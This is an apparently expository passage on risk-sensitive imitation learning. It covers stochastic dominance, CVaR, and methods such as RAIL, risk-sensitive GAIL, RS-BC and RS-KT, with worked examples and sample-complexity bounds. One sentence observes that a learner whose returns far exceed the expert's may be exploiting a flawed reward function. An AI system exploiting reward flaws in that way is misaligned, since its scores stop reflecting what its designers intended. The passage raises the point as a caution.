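In both examples, matching the variance as well as the mean is enough to make the learner's return distribution the same as the expert's. In Example 1, the expert's variance is 0, so a learner with the same mean and variance must also get 10 every time. In Example 2, returns lie between 0 and 2 and average 1, so only a policy that gets 0 or 2 with equal probability can have the expert's variance of 1.

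These experts have the lowest and highest possible variance. Suppose instead that the expert has the rare windfall from the table and the learner has the rare disaster. Both have a mean return of 10 and a variance of 19, but the worst 5% of outcomes average 9 for the expert and −9 for the learner. The Wasserstein distance between their return distributions is 3.6, almost twice the distance from either one to a constant return of 10.

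Other measures of spread can also fail to tell two distributions apart. Resin and colleagues compare two distributions that are mirror images of each other. In the first, half the outcomes are spread evenly from 0 to 4 and half from 4 to 6. In the second, half are spread evenly from 1 to 3 and half from 3 to 7. The two have the same mean, the same variance and the same width for every central interval, such as the range that holds the middle 50% or 90% of outcomes. But their Wasserstein distance is 0.5, and the worst 5% of outcomes average 0.2 in the first and 1.1 in the second.

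The related 2-Wasserstein distance is the square root of the average squared difference between quantiles. Resin and colleagues, citing earlier work, write its square as the sum of three parts: the squared difference in means, the squared difference in standard deviations, and a remainder that reflects the difference in shape. For the windfall expert and the disaster learner, the first two parts are zero and the remainder is 36, so matching the mean and standard deviation does not remove the difference in shape.

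A penalty on variance can favour the worse of two options. Engineers sometimes use one instead of matching variance, on the assumption that less is better. Johnstone and Lindley (2013), in *Mean–Variance and Expected Utility*, give the example of two lottery tickets that each lose 5 half the time. Otherwise one pays 25 and the other pays 45. The second ticket has the higher variance, 625 against 225, only because its prize is bigger. Nobody would prefer the first, but a large enough penalty on variance would favour it. The penalty can also distort behaviour during an episode. Mannor and Tsitsiklis point out that after unexpectedly large early gains, a decision-maker may seek losses to bring the total back towards its average.

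Adding skewness, which measures whether the long tail lies above or below the mean, does not give a reliable ranking either. Compare a policy that gets 5 or 15 with equal probability with one that gets 0 in 5% of episodes, 30 in 2.5% and 10 in the rest. Both average 10. The second has lower variance (15 against 25) and positive skewness, while the first has zero skewness. The second policy's worst 5% of outcomes average 0, compared with 5 for the first, even though the usual rule that cautious people prefer low variance and positive skewness favors the second. Brockett and Garven (1998) construct smooth, single-peaked distributions with equal means for which the same rule fails, and show that such distributions exist for any commonly used utility function.

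*Risk, Return, Skewness and Preference* extends the argument to all higher moments. Two distributions can share the moments being compared and still have very different certainty equivalents, the guaranteed amounts a person would accept in exchange for each gamble. If returns are bounded, the full infinite list of moments determines the distribution, but a learner that matches only the first few can still differ from the expert in the outcomes that matter most to her.

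## Stochastic dominance and other ways to compare return distributions

A learner whose returns are lower than the expert's at some quantiles and higher at others may suit one user and not another, because people weigh gains and losses differently. If the learner's return is at least as high as the expert's at every quantile, everyone who prefers higher returns can accept the learner. Economists call this condition first-order stochastic dominance (FSD).

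### First-order stochastic dominance

The learner's return distribution dominates the expert's if, at every threshold z, the learner is no more likely than the expert to finish at or below z:

F_L(z) ≤ F_E(z) for every z

Ogryczak and Ruszczyński, in *Dual Stochastic Dominance and Related Mean-Risk Models*, give the equivalent condition on quantiles:

F_L⁻¹(v) ≥ F_E⁻¹(v) for every v between 0 and 1

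The learner's return distribution dominates the expert's if its cumulative distribution function never rises above the expert's. The shortfall is then zero. By this definition, two identical distributions dominate each other. Dominance is strict if the learner's function is also below the expert's for at least one return value.

The taxi driver always earns 1. A learner that works every afternoon earns 1 or 2 with equal probability, so it dominates the driver. The coin-tossing learner earns 0 on a quarter of its days and 2 on another quarter, so neither it nor the driver dominates the other. In the earlier lottery example, both tickets lose 5 half the time, and otherwise the first pays 25 and the second pays 45. The second ticket dominates the first, although its variance is higher.

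*Rules for ordering uncertain prospects* (Hadar and Russell, 1969) connected dominance to preferences. The learner dominates the expert exactly when the learner's expected utility is at least as high as the expert's under every non-decreasing utility function. The MIT lecture notes *Stochastic Dominance* contain a short proof.

Suppose first that the learner dominates. Let v be a number drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and let the expert's return be F_E⁻¹(v) and the learner's be F_L⁻¹(v). Each return then has the right distribution, and the learner's return is at least as high as the expert's in every draw. A utility function that never falls as returns rise therefore gives the learner at least as much utility in every draw, and so on average too.

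If dominance fails, there is some threshold z* that the learner is less likely than the expert to exceed. Suppose a user's utility is 1 for returns above z* and 0 otherwise, perhaps because she has a debt to pay. Her expected utility is the probability of exceeding z*, so she prefers the expert, and users do not unanimously favor the learner.

The expert and learner share a draw of v only in the proof. When they run separately, a learner whose return distribution dominates the expert's can still earn less than the expert on a particular day.

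### One formula for several criteria

Let a be the lowest possible return and b the highest. As a return climbs from a, utility rises by u′(z) dz at each level z that the return passes, and it passes z with probability P(X > z). So

E[u(X)] = u(a) + the integral of u′(z) · P(X > z) from z = a to z = b

Subtracting the learner's expected utility from the expert's leaves

E[u(expert)] − E[u(learner)] = the integral of u′(z) · [F_L(z) − F_E(z)]

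Leshno and Levy (2002) obtain the same formula by integration by parts in *Preferred by "All" and Preferred by "Most" Decision Makers*. The slope u′(z) is how much a user values a small increase in return at level z, and the bracketed term depends only on the two policies. Most criteria in use differ only in which slopes they allow.

In the example where the expert always gets 10 and the learner gets 11 in 95% of episodes and −9 in the rest, the bracket is 0.05 for returns between −9 and 10 and −0.95 for returns between 10 and 11. If the slope is 1 everywhere, we are comparing means, and the two parts cancel (0.05 × 19 − 0.95 × 1 = 0).

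Suppose a user's utility function can have any slope from 0 to 1 at each return. The user who objects most to the learner has slope 1 up to a return of 10 and slope 0 above it, so she counts all of the learner's losses relative to the expert and ignores its gains. Her expected utility is 0.95 higher with the expert than with the learner. This largest difference is the one-sided gap, or shortfall, and it is zero exactly when the learner dominates the expert.

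Allowing utility functions with slopes between −1 and 1 includes users who dislike higher returns. The user with the strongest preference for the expert over this learner wants a return of exactly 10 and loses utility at the same rate above and below it. Her expected utility is 1.9 higher with the expert, which equals the Wasserstein distance between the two return distributions. Hardly anyone wants less money or a slower delivery for its own sake, so this class is too wide to describe real preferences. It makes sense when any departure from the expert counts as an error.

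Second-order stochastic dominance uses slopes that are never negative and never rise as returns rise. These are the utilities of people who want more and dislike risk, since each further unit is worth no more to them than the last. The learner dominates the expert in this sense if, for every target t, it misses the target by no more on average:

E[max(t − learner's return, 0)] ≤ E[max(t − expert's return, 0)] for every t

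First-order dominance implies second-order dominance, which implies a mean at least as high. When the means are equal, *Stochastic Dominance* gives another test for second-order dominance, which is that the worse distribution must equal the better one plus noise that averages zero for every value of the better return. The three learners compared earlier, with a rare disaster, a rare windfall and an even gamble, each get 10 plus noise that averages zero, so the expert who always gets 10 dominates all of them in the second order.

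The result reverses for the expert who tosses one coin and repeats the chosen action. Her return is 0 or 2, while the learner's is 0, 1 or 2. Replacing each of the learner's returns of 1 with a fair gamble between 0 and 2 gives the expert's distribution, so the learner dominates her. Every risk-averse user would accept the learner in place of the expert, but the expert herself would not if she needed a return of 2.

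Conditional value at risk fits the formula less neatly. From a duality that Ogryczak and Ruszczyński prove, it follows that

CVaR at level α = the maximum over t of t − E[max(t − X, 0)]/α

The maximised expression is the expected utility of someone whose utility function has slope 1/α below t and slope 0 above it. The best t depends on the return distribution, so two policies may be evaluated with different utility functions. One policy dominates another in the second order exactly when its CVaR is at least as high at every level from 0 to 100%. A higher CVaR at a single level is not enough to establish dominance. The windfall learner has a higher CVaR than the disaster learner at every level below 50% and a lower one between 50% and 100%, so neither dominates the other even in the second order.

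Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of returns. Equivalently, it is the largest difference in expected utility over all utility functions with values between 0 and 1, however steep. A learner that always gets 9.99 is at a total variation of 1, the maximum, from an expert who always gets 10, but at a Wasserstein distance of only 0.01. Total variation limits the chance of a disaster but not its size. A loss of a million in one episode out of a thousand adds only 0.001 to total variation, but 1,000 to the Wasserstein distance.

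| Criterion | Utilities it covers | Expert's lead over the rare-disaster learner | Who should care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Slope 1 everywhere | 0 | Someone who adds up many small, independent episodes |
| One-sided gap (zero means FSD) | Slopes between 0 and 1 | 0.95 | Someone who wants more, where the attitude to risk is unknown or disputed |
| Wasserstein distance | Slopes between −1 and 1 | 1.9 | Someone who wants to reproduce or predict the expert's returns |
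| Second-order dominance | Slopes that are never negative and never rise | Expert dominates | A group whose members all dislike risk, but to different degrees |
| CVaR, worst 5% | Slope 20 below a threshold, 0 above it | 19 | An operator who must limit the damage in a stated share of cases |
| Total variation | Any values between 0 and 1 | 1 | Someone who must limit changes in the chance of any event, whatever its size |

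A large enough penalty on variance selects the dominated lottery ticket. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński recommend penalties that avoid this, such as the average amount by which outcomes fall below the mean, counting outcomes above the mean as zero. This penalty is 7.5 for the first ticket and 12.5 for the second. Subtracting it with a weight of 1 from their means of 10 and 20 gives scores of 2.5 and 7.5. The score never contradicts second-order dominance if the weight is at most 1.

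### Weighting outcomes by rank

A utility function weighs outcomes by their size. A distortion risk measure weighs them by rank:

M(X) = the integral of w(v) · F_X⁻¹(v) from v = 0 to v = 1

The weights w(v) are never negative and average 1. If they all equal 1, M is the mean. If they equal 1/α for the worst fraction α of outcomes and 0 for the rest, M is the CVaR.

A learner that dominates the expert has quantiles at least as high, so it scores at least as high under every distortion risk measure. Wu and colleagues prove the converse, that a learner scoring at least as high under every such measure must dominate. If its quantiles were lower over some range of ranks, the expert would score higher under a measure with all its weight on that range. First-order dominance therefore means that all users rate the learner at least as high as the expert, whether they weigh outcomes by size or by rank.

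A single measure cannot establish dominance. For example, an expert might get 9 in 95% of episodes and 29 in the other 5%, while the learner always gets 9.5. The learner's CVaR at 5% is higher, 9.5 against 9, but its mean is lower, so it does not dominate the expert.

Spectral risk measures restrict the weights so that worse outcomes never count less than better ones. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) use them in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* to control harmful output from language models. Their weights rise with the outcome because they measure costs; for returns, the weights fall as the return rises. They suggest that a medical system might need near-zero tolerance for harmful answers, while a general assistant could accept a more permissive trade-off. Any falling set of weights is a mixture of CVaR weights at different levels, so one return distribution second-order dominates another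 exactly when every spectral risk measure rates it at least as good.

The earlier limit on the CVaR gap extends to all these measures: the expert's lead is at most the largest weight times the shortfall.

### Ordering or matching

Stochastic dominance ranks two policies rather than making them alike, as matching does. Chittepu and colleagues note that the one-sided gap is not a distance, because it changes when the two distributions are swapped and can be zero when they differ. Matching would treat the taxi learner's extra earnings from working every afternoon as error.

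The two aims coincide if the means are equal, because a learner with no shortfall then has no excess either. Requiring both dominance and an equal mean is therefore the same as requiring an exact match, and a learner that strictly dominates always has a higher mean.

Dominating the expert's return distribution can also be easier than matching it. No Markovian learner comes within 0.5 of the taxi driver's return distribution, but the simplest one, which works every afternoon, dominates it because she passes up earnings. Dominance is harder if the expert already uses her memory to get the most from the task.

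No Markovian learner dominates the expert from the earlier example, who gambles for €150 if she already has €1,000 and takes a certain €50 if she has nothing. She ends with €50 half the time, €1,000 a quarter of the time and €1,150 a quarter of the time. A Markovian learner that ever gambles sometimes ends with nothing, which she never does. One that never gambles ends with at most €1,050, less than the €1,150 she sometimes gets.

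Dominance is the better aim when users want a higher return but nobody knows, or can agree on, how much risk is acceptable, as when an engineer delivers a learner to unknown customers. The dominance guarantee covers all of these customers, but only if the return includes everything that matters to them. If the reward function is flawed, a learner whose returns far exceed the expert's may be exploiting the flaw, and a learner whose returns stay close to the expert's may be safer.

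Matching is also the right aim when the purpose is to reproduce or predict the expert's behavior. Traffic engineers who simulate human drivers want the simulated drivers to arrive late as often as real ones do. A simulated driver with better returns would make the predictions worse. Matching is also right when the expert wants a particular outcome, such as a fixed temperature, and the recorded return does not reflect that aim.

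Inverse reinforcement learning reverses the ordering. Wu and colleagues look for a reward distribution under which the expert does at least as well as the learner. They point out that a distance alone does not determine which of the two should do better.

The mean is enough when many small, independent stakes add up, as they do for the delivery company. Even for the learner with the rare disaster, the standard deviation of the return falls from 4.36 for a single episode to 0.04 for the average over 10,000 independent episodes.

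### Most pairs are unranked

The main objection to dominance is that it rarely applies. It is a partial order, so for many pairs of policies neither dominates the other. A learner whose worst possible return is lower than the expert's cannot dominate the expert, however rare that return is and however well the learner does otherwise.

Leshno and Levy compare a prospect with a mean of 1,000,000 and a standard deviation of 10.1 to one with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 10. If both are normally distributed, neither dominates. The first has a larger standard deviation and therefore a thicker lower tail, so the two cumulative distribution functions cross, about ten million standard deviations below the means. The cumulative distribution functions of two normal distributions with different standard deviations always cross, so neither distribution can first-order dominate the other.

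Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024) note in *Beyond Expectations* that a training program cannot simply search for the policy that dominates all others, because there may be none. Under mild conditions, though, there is at least one policy that no other policy dominates. To find one approximately, they score a pair of policies by the largest amount, over a chosen range of thresholds, by which the first policy's cumulative distribution function exceeds the second's. For second-order dominance, they use the running integrals of these functions instead. Their program starts from some policy, repeatedly searches for another that improves on the current one by a set margin at every threshold in the range, and stops when it can find none.

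Imitation is easier in one respect, because the learner only has to dominate a fixed benchmark, the expert. Rare outcomes are still a problem. No finite number of test episodes can rule out occasional returns below the expert's minimum, so testing alone cannot establish exact dominance over an expert like the one who always gets 10.

### Almost stochastic dominance

Leshno and Levy reply to the objection by tolerating a small violation. In terms of excess and shortfall, the learner almost dominates the expert at tolerance ε if

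shortfall / (shortfall + excess) ≤ ε, for some ε between 0 and 1/2

Their example is a choice between a certain $1 and a gamble with a 99% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Strict dominance cannot rank the two, because someone who places no value on money beyond the first dollar would take the certain $1. The gamble's shortfall is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, and its excess is 0.99 × 999,999, or about 990,000. The violation is about one part in 99 million, so the gamble almost dominates at any practical tolerance.

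The tolerance has an exact meaning in terms of utility. The user least favourable to the learner has her steepest slope where the learner is behind and her shallowest where it is ahead. She accepts the learner if

steepest slope × shortfall ≤ shallowest slope × excess

Almost dominance at tolerance ε therefore holds exactly when the learner is acceptable to every user whose utility function has a steepest slope at most 1/ε − 1 times its shallowest. At ε = 5%, the maximum ratio is 19. As ε approaches 0, the rule becomes first-order dominance. As ε approaches 1/2, only users with constant slopes remain, so the rule compares means.

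If a learner matches the expert's mean return but not the full distribution, its excess and shortfall are equal. Its violation is then exactly 1/2, which exceeds every permitted tolerance, so a learner with a different distribution needs a higher mean return than the expert to qualify. Suppose the expert always gets 10 and the learner still gets −9 in 5% of episodes. To almost dominate the expert at ε = 5%, the learner must get at least 29 in the other 95%. Its shortfall is 0.05 × 19 = 0.95, and its excess is then 0.95 × 19 = 18.05, which is 19 times the shortfall.

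Repetition can reduce the violation. Suppose the learner gets 11.2 in 95% of episodes and −8.8 in the rest, an average of 10.2. The violation is 45% for a single episode, but a little over 2% for the average return over 1,000 independent episodes. This makes more precise the claim that the mean is enough for many small stakes, provided that the learner's mean is actually higher.

Leshno and Levy use the same idea in an old dispute about whether long-term investors should hold more shares and fewer bonds. In their example shares never dominate bonds, but the violation of dominance shrinks towards zero as the horizon lengthens. Paul Samuelson had objected that the horizon does not affect the choice between shares and bonds for an investor with constant relative risk aversion, whose attitude to a percentage gain or loss does not depend on her wealth. Leshno and Levy call such preferences extreme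 when they favour bonds over a long horizon, but concede that the label is rather subjective.

Samuelson's objection has some merit, because the rule can exclude standard utility functions as well as odd ones, such as indifference to a million dollars. The logarithm, for example, has slope 1/z, so at ε = 5% the rule covers it only if the highest possible return is at most 19 times the lowest, and never if returns can reach zero. Long horizons widen the range of possible wealth, so a fixed tolerance excludes more investors with such utilities even as the violation falls.

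The second-order version needed a correction because Leshno and Levy measured its violation by areas between the cumulative distribution functions, as in the first-order rule. *Revisiting Almost Second-Degree Stochastic Dominance* (Tzeng, Huang and Shih, 2013) confirmed the first-order theorem but gave a counterexample to the second-order one. One lottery pays 2 with probability 3/4 and 5 otherwise. Another pays 1 with probability 1/4 and 3 otherwise. Under the old rule, the first lottery almost dominates the second with a violation of 20%, but Tzeng and colleagues construct a risk-averse utility function, within the class the rule was meant to cover, under which the second lottery is better. Their rule measures areas between the running integrals of the distribution functions, which raises the violation to 37.5%, and still requires a mean at least as high. *Almost Stochastic Dominance for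 Most Risk-Averse Decision Makers* proposes a further version that also excludes extremely risk-averse utilities.

For imitation, the choice of ε matters more than these refinements. Suppose the expert always gets 10, while the learner gets 12 except in one episode out of 10,000, when it gets −990. The shortfall is 0.1 and the excess is about 2, so the violation is 4.8% and the learner almost dominates at ε = 5%. Accepting this learner is reasonable if the returns are money and the user can afford the loss. But if −990 stands for a serious injury, the rule allows exactly the kind of outcome that made the average inadequate. Leshno and Levy suggest setting ε by experiment, raising the best prize in a gamble until 95% of subjects choose the gamble. The result depends on how people feel about the prizes on offer, so a tolerance found with sums of money should not be applied to injuries.

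## Matching the tail or the whole return distribution when the reward is known

The first attempts to imitate more than an expert's average return kept an existing method and added a term for bad outcomes. In *RAIL*, Santara, Naik and colleagues (2017) started from GAIL, the adversarial method in which a classifier learns to tell the learner's state-action pairs from the expert's. They ran experts and GAIL-trained policies for 250 episodes each on two simulated robots, a one-legged hopper and a humanoid, and found that the GAIL policies had more episodes with very low returns than the experts.

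These experts were Markovian neural networks, which chose each action from the current state alone. An exact match of occupancy measures would therefore have reproduced their bad episodes at the right rate, so the heavier tails point to an inexact match rather than missing memory. Lacotte, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2018), in *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, proved that a small mismatch can be enough to cause a large difference in the tail. If the two occupancy measures are a Wasserstein distance δ apart, and the reward changes no faster than the state-action pair does, the expected returns differ by at most δ. The CVaRs at level α, however, can differ by δ/α, which is 20δ for the worst 5% of episodes.

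### Adding a tail term to adversarial imitation

RAIL, short for risk-averse imitation learning, adds the average of the learner's worst 10% of episodes to GAIL's objective. Santara and colleagues work with costs, so the worst episodes are those with the highest totals. Let C be the total cost of an episode, computed from the classifier's output because the true cost is unknown. The objective is

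minimise over π and ν, maximise over the classifier: GAIL's objective + λ · (ν + E[max(C − ν, 0)]/0.1)

At the best threshold ν, the expression in brackets is the average cost of the worst 10%. This is the cost version of the earlier formula for CVaR as a maximum over t. In each round, the program runs the current policy, scores its episodes with the classifier, then adjusts the classifier, policy and threshold by gradient steps. The weight λ was between 0.25 and 0.75 in the experiments.

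The table shows the average return in the worst 10% of 50 test episodes under each task's true reward, with costs turned back into returns so that higher is better.

| Task | Expert | GAIL | RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher (an arm) | −6.3 | −13.3 | −9.4 |
| Hopper | 2,675 | 1,348 | 3,728 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,357 | 2,221 | 2,946 |
| Walker | 2,311 | 3,359 | 3,940 |
| Humanoid | 4,591 | 1,299 | 4,640 |

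RAIL had a better tail than GAIL on every task, but each figure averages only about five episodes. RAIL's tail was also better than the expert's on three tasks, by 39% on Hopper and 71% on Walker, though GAIL's was already better than the expert's on Walker. A better tail than the expert's may be welcome, but it isn't imitation of the expert's attitude to risk. Santara and colleagues did not intend it to be, since they set out to reduce the tail risk of GAIL policies whatever risks the expert was willing to take.

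Lacotte and colleagues object that RAIL compares the learner's tail with the expert's average, so the objective doesn't include the expert's tail. They also ran the same GAIL code and did not find the poor tails that Santara and colleagues had reported. This did not surprise them, because the simulated robots move deterministically, so only the randomness of the policies can make the returns vary.

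Their own method, risk-sensitive GAIL, looks for the highest expected return among policies whose CVaR is at least as high as the expert's:

maximise over π: J_r(π), subject to CVaR_r(π) ≥ CVaR_r(expert)

The reward r is unknown, so the program lets r vary over a class, as GAIL does, and puts a price λ on falling short in the tail:

maximise over λ ≥ 0, minimise over π, maximise over r: [J_r(expert) − J_r(π)] + λ · [CVaR_r(expert) − CVaR_r(π)]

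The objective's remaining terms are GAIL's entropy and penalty terms, and setting λ = 0 recovers GAIL. CVaR is an average that gives weight only to the worst episodes, and each such reweighting of episodes has its own occupancy measure. The method therefore compares sets of reweighted occupancy measures, whereas GAIL compares a single pair.

Lacotte and colleagues added noise to four standard tasks and gave each method 100 demonstrations. In one task, CartPole, a program keeps a pole upright by pushing a cart left or right. They changed it so that each push in one direction had a one-in-five chance of being given a random strength, from zero to eight times the normal force. The results below are averages over the last 100 policies of ten training runs.

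| CartPole | Expert | GAIL | RAIL | Risk-sensitive GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected return | 333 | 296 | 315 | 319 |
| Average of the worst 30% | 294 | 109 ± 36 | 163 ± 19 | 208 ± 17 |

GAIL's average return was 11% below the expert's, but its tail average was 63% below. Risk-sensitive GAIL closed a little over half of the tail gap. On the noisy versions of Hopper and Walker, it also had a higher tail average than GAIL and RAIL, but its lead over RAIL was well within the margin of error. On the fourth task, swinging up a pendulum, all three methods were far below the expert.

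Its lead was clearer when Lacotte and colleagues kept only the best ten of the last 100 policies for each measure. An engineer who does not know the true reward could not make that selection.

### What one tail level misses

A learner can match the expert's mean return and its CVaR at one level exactly and still be much more dangerous. Suppose the expert gets 10 in 90% of episodes and 0 in the rest. The learner also gets 10 in 90% of episodes, but gets 1 in 9.9% and −99 in the remaining 0.1%. Both have a mean of 9 and average 0 over their worst 10% of episodes. Over the worst 1%, the expert still averages 0, but the learner averages −9. Matching CVaR at 1% as well would expose this difference, but could still miss a rarer disaster.

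The mean and one CVaR also give little information about good outcomes. With a tail level of 10%, they fix the average return of the best 90% of episodes but not how returns spread around that average, which matters to an expert who is trying to reach a target.

The constraint in risk-sensitive GAIL is also one-sided. In the taxi example, with earnings as the reward, the constrained problem selects the learner that works every afternoon, which dominates the driver but does not reproduce her earnings.

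Lazzati and Metelli also object that RAIL and risk-sensitive GAIL produce Markovian policies, even though the best policy for a problem involving CVaR generally depends on what has happened so far. Choosing a different tail level does not remove this limitation.

### Inferring the expert's utility function

Instead of choosing a tail level, an engineer could try to learn the expert's attitude to risk from the demonstrations. In work on learning utilities first posted in 2024, Lazzati and Metelli assume that the reward r is known and that the expert maximises the expected utility of the total return, and they aim to find the utility function U. They asked 15 members of their lab what they would do in a five-step problem with money as the reward, and ten gave answers that no Markovian policy could produce. The sample is small, but it suggests that dependence on past earnings occurs in practice.

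Many utility functions explain the same behaviour. If a person prefers a certain €50 to an even chance of €150 or nothing, and U(0) = 0, we learn only that U(50) is at least half of U(150). This is true of someone slightly cautious and of someone who would never gamble. Lazzati and Metelli prove that two utilities can fit the same demonstrations equally well and still recommend different policies if the rewards or transition probabilities change. Even in the original environment, a policy that is almost optimal for one utility can be much worse for the other.

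Demonstrations from several environments help narrow down the expert's utility function. If the same person gambles when the certain amount is only €40, then U(40) is at most half of U(150), which rules out the more cautious utilities. Only one utility remains if we know the expert's optimal policies for every possible reward and transition rule.

Lazzati and Metelli give two algorithms for realistic amounts of data. CATY-UL tests whether a proposed utility is compatible with the demonstrations by checking whether the expert's expected utility is close to the highest that any policy could achieve. TRACTOR-UL searches for a compatible utility. At each step, it computes the best policy for its current guess, then lowers the utility of returns that this policy gets more often than the expert and raises the utility of those it gets less often.

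An engineer who only wants to imitate the expert in one environment can train the learner to match the expert's return distribution, which is observable in the demonstrations, without determining which utility is correct.

### Matching the whole return distribution

Return distribution matching does this. With a known reward, the problem is

minimise over π: W(returns of π, returns of the expert)

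where W is the Wasserstein distance. Suppose that each of H steps earns between 0 and 1, so that returns lie between 0 and H, and that the learner achieves W ≤ ε. By the earlier bounds, its expected return is then within ε of the expert's and its CVaR at level α within ε/α. Lazzati and Metelli show that its variance is also within 4Hε, because the square of a return changes at most 2H times as fast as the return itself. The average squared return is therefore within 2Hε of the expert's, and so is the square of the average.

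For a five-step task and ε = 0.01, the mean is within 0.01, the average of the worst 5% within 0.2, and the variance within 0.2. For the worst 0.1%, the bound is 10, which exceeds the whole range of returns and so guarantees nothing. Matching the distribution this closely avoids having to choose a single tail level, but it does not solve the problem of very rare disasters.

Lazzati and Metelli chose the Wasserstein distance partly because total variation would require too much data. They construct a reward in which each step affects a different decimal place of the return, so every trajectory has a different return. Total variation treats two returns as completely different even if they differ only in a distant decimal place, while the Wasserstein distance is barely affected by such small differences. In their example, the expert's last action can depend on the entire history, and a learner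 can only guess that action after a history that is missing from the demonstrations. With 11 states and 11 steps, the expected total variation is at least 0.18 for any number of demonstrations below ten billion, even though the learner knows the reward and the transition probabilities.

### Remembering the reward earned so far

Choosing a better distance does not help a learner that lacks the necessary memory. In Lazzati and Metelli's three-step taxi example, every Markovian learner stays at least 0.5 away from the driver. A policy that uses the entire history would solve this, but the number of histories grows exponentially with the length of the task.

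Their remedy is to give the policy one extra input, the reward accumulated so far in the episode. Bäuerle and Rieder had shown in 2014 that this input is all an agent needs to maximise an expected utility of the return. Lazzati and Metelli prove that it is also enough to copy the returns of any expert, whatever she remembers and whatever her reasons. At step t, in state s and with accumulated reward g, the learner chooses each action as often as the expert does in that situation:

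π(a | s, g, t) = P(expert is in s with total g at step t and takes a) / P(expert is in s with total g at step t)

The proof is by induction on the steps of the episode. The learner and expert start in the same state with a total of 0. Suppose that at some step they have the same probability of being in each state with each total. By the formula, they also have the same probability of taking each action there. The action determines the reward, and the environment draws the next state by the same rule for both, so the probabilities agree at the next step too. At the end of the episode the total is the return, so the learner's return has the same distribution as the expert's.

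This construction adds the running total to the state of the Markovian twin described earlier. Unlike the taxi driver's coin-tossing twin, the new twin distinguishes afternoons that start with earnings of 0, when the driver always works, from those that start with 1, when she never does. The new twin also copies the expert who tosses one coin and repeats her first action, because the first reward shows how the coin fell.

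The learner's policy still uses nothing from the past except the total reward so far. If an expert reaches the same state with the same total by two routes and then behaves differently depending on the route, the learner mixes the two behaviours. Its return distribution matches the expert's, but it may produce trajectories that the expert never would.

With some rewards, such as those in the decimal example, every history has a different total, so remembering the total means remembering the whole history. Lazzati and Metelli therefore round each reward to the nearest multiple of a grid spacing θ. Sums of rounded rewards are also multiples of θ, so there are only about H/θ possible totals. Storing the policy takes one number for each combination of state, action, step and total.

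Rounding changes each reward by at most θ/2 and so changes a return by at most Hθ/2. If the learner follows the formula with rounded totals, its rounded returns have exactly the expert's distribution. The true returns of each can differ from the rounded ones by Hθ/2, which gives

W(returns of the learner, returns of the expert) ≤ Hθ

For five steps and θ = 0.05, returns range from 0 to 5, the bound is 0.25, and the policy has to distinguish about 100 totals. Halving θ halves the bound but doubles the number of totals the policy has to distinguish.

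### RS-BC: counting what the expert did

RS-BC (risk-sensitive behaviour cloning) estimates this policy from demonstrations alone, without the transition probabilities. It is ordinary behavioural cloning with the running total of rewards as an additional input. For each step in a recorded episode, the method adds up the rounded rewards received before that step. It then counts how often the expert took each action for each combination of step, state and total. The learner chooses actions in the same proportions as the expert did for that combination. If a combination doesn't appear in the demonstrations, the learner chooses at random among all actions.

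With θ = ε/(4H), Lazzati and Metelli prove that RS-BC comes within ε of the expert's return distribution with probability 1 − δ if the number of demonstrations is about

S · H⁶ · (A + ln(1/δ)) · ln(1/δ) / ε³

up to constants and further logarithms, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions. The best known bound for ordinary imitation grows like SAH³/ε². The additional 1/ε arises because greater accuracy requires a finer grid, which divides the same demonstrations among more totals. Part of the H⁶ comes from a pessimistic step in the proof, which treats any error in the return as if it could be as large as H.

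The bound is polynomial, so it avoids the exponential growth that comes with arbitrary memory, but it is far too large to guide practice. For two states, two actions, five steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the constants in the proof give a bound of about 50 trillion demonstrations. On random problems of this size, RS-BC needed fewer than 80 demonstrations to bring its average error below 0.1.

### RS-KT: planning towards the expert's returns

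RS-KT (risk-sensitive imitation with known transition) requires knowing the transition probabilities as well as the reward. It estimates the expert's return distribution by adding up the rounded rewards in each demonstration and recording the fraction of demonstrations with each total. It then computes the policy whose return distribution is closest to this estimate, among policies that use the state, step and running total.

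The second step is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves efficiently. Its main unknowns are the frequencies d(s, g, a, t) with which the learner is in state s with total g at step t and takes action a. The program has to satisfy these conditions:

- All episodes start in the initial state with a total of 0.
- The frequency of reaching each state and total equals the flow into it from the previous step, given the transition probabilities and the rounded rewards.
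- The frequency of each final return is the sum of d over all last steps that lead to it.

The program finds the frequencies d that minimise the area between the learner's cumulative distribution function and the histogram's, subject to these conditions. Dividing d(s, g, a, t) by its sum over actions then gives the policy. Because the state includes the running total, the occupancy measure d determines the whole return distribution, whereas an occupancy measure over the original states determines only expected returns.

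RS-BC and RS-KT use the taxi driver's data differently. If the only demonstration is a quiet morning followed by an afternoon's work, RS-BC learns to work after a quiet morning. It has no data on what to do after a busy one, so it then works or stops with equal probability. Its return is 2 on a quarter of its days, which puts its return distribution 0.25 away from the driver's. RS-KT uses only the demonstration's return, which was 1. From its model of the day, it computes that working after quiet mornings and stopping after busy ones gives a return of 1 every time, so it matches the driver exactly. One demonstration is enough here because her return never varies.

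In general, RS-KT needs enough demonstrations to estimate a distribution of single numbers. By a standard result, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, the cumulative distribution function of N samples lies within a distance e of the true one at every point, with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−2Ne²). On returns between 0 and H, the area between the two functions is then at most He. The number of demonstrations required for an error of ε therefore grows like

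H² · ln(1/δ) / ε²

and does not depend on the number of states or actions. Working through the proof for the five-step example gives about 74,000 demonstrations, compared with 50 trillion for RS-BC. Ordinary imitation cannot avoid a dependence on the number of states, even with known transition probabilities.

In exchange for this efficiency, RS-KT loses information about how the expert behaved, because the states and actions in the demonstrations affect the result only through the total reward. If two very different routes lead to the same returns, it may choose the one the expert never took. It also fails if the model of the environment is wrong, whereas RS-BC doesn't need a model.

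### Simulations

In the experiment on 50 small random problems that produced the earlier cloning results, Lazzati and Metelli also tested RS-BC, RS-KT and MIMIC-MD, with between 20 and 10,000 demonstrations each. MIMIC-MD is an existing method that uses the transition probabilities but produces Markovian policies. The table shows the average Wasserstein distance from the expert's returns after 10,000 demonstrations.

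| Method | Expert with memory, θ = 0.05 | Expert with memory, θ = 0.5 | Markovian expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| RS-BC | 0.005 | 0.022 | 0.004 |
| RS-KT | 0.011 | 0.106 | 0.010 |
| Cloning | 0.068 | 0.068 | 0.003 |
| MIMIC-MD | 0.068 | 0.068 | 0.005 |

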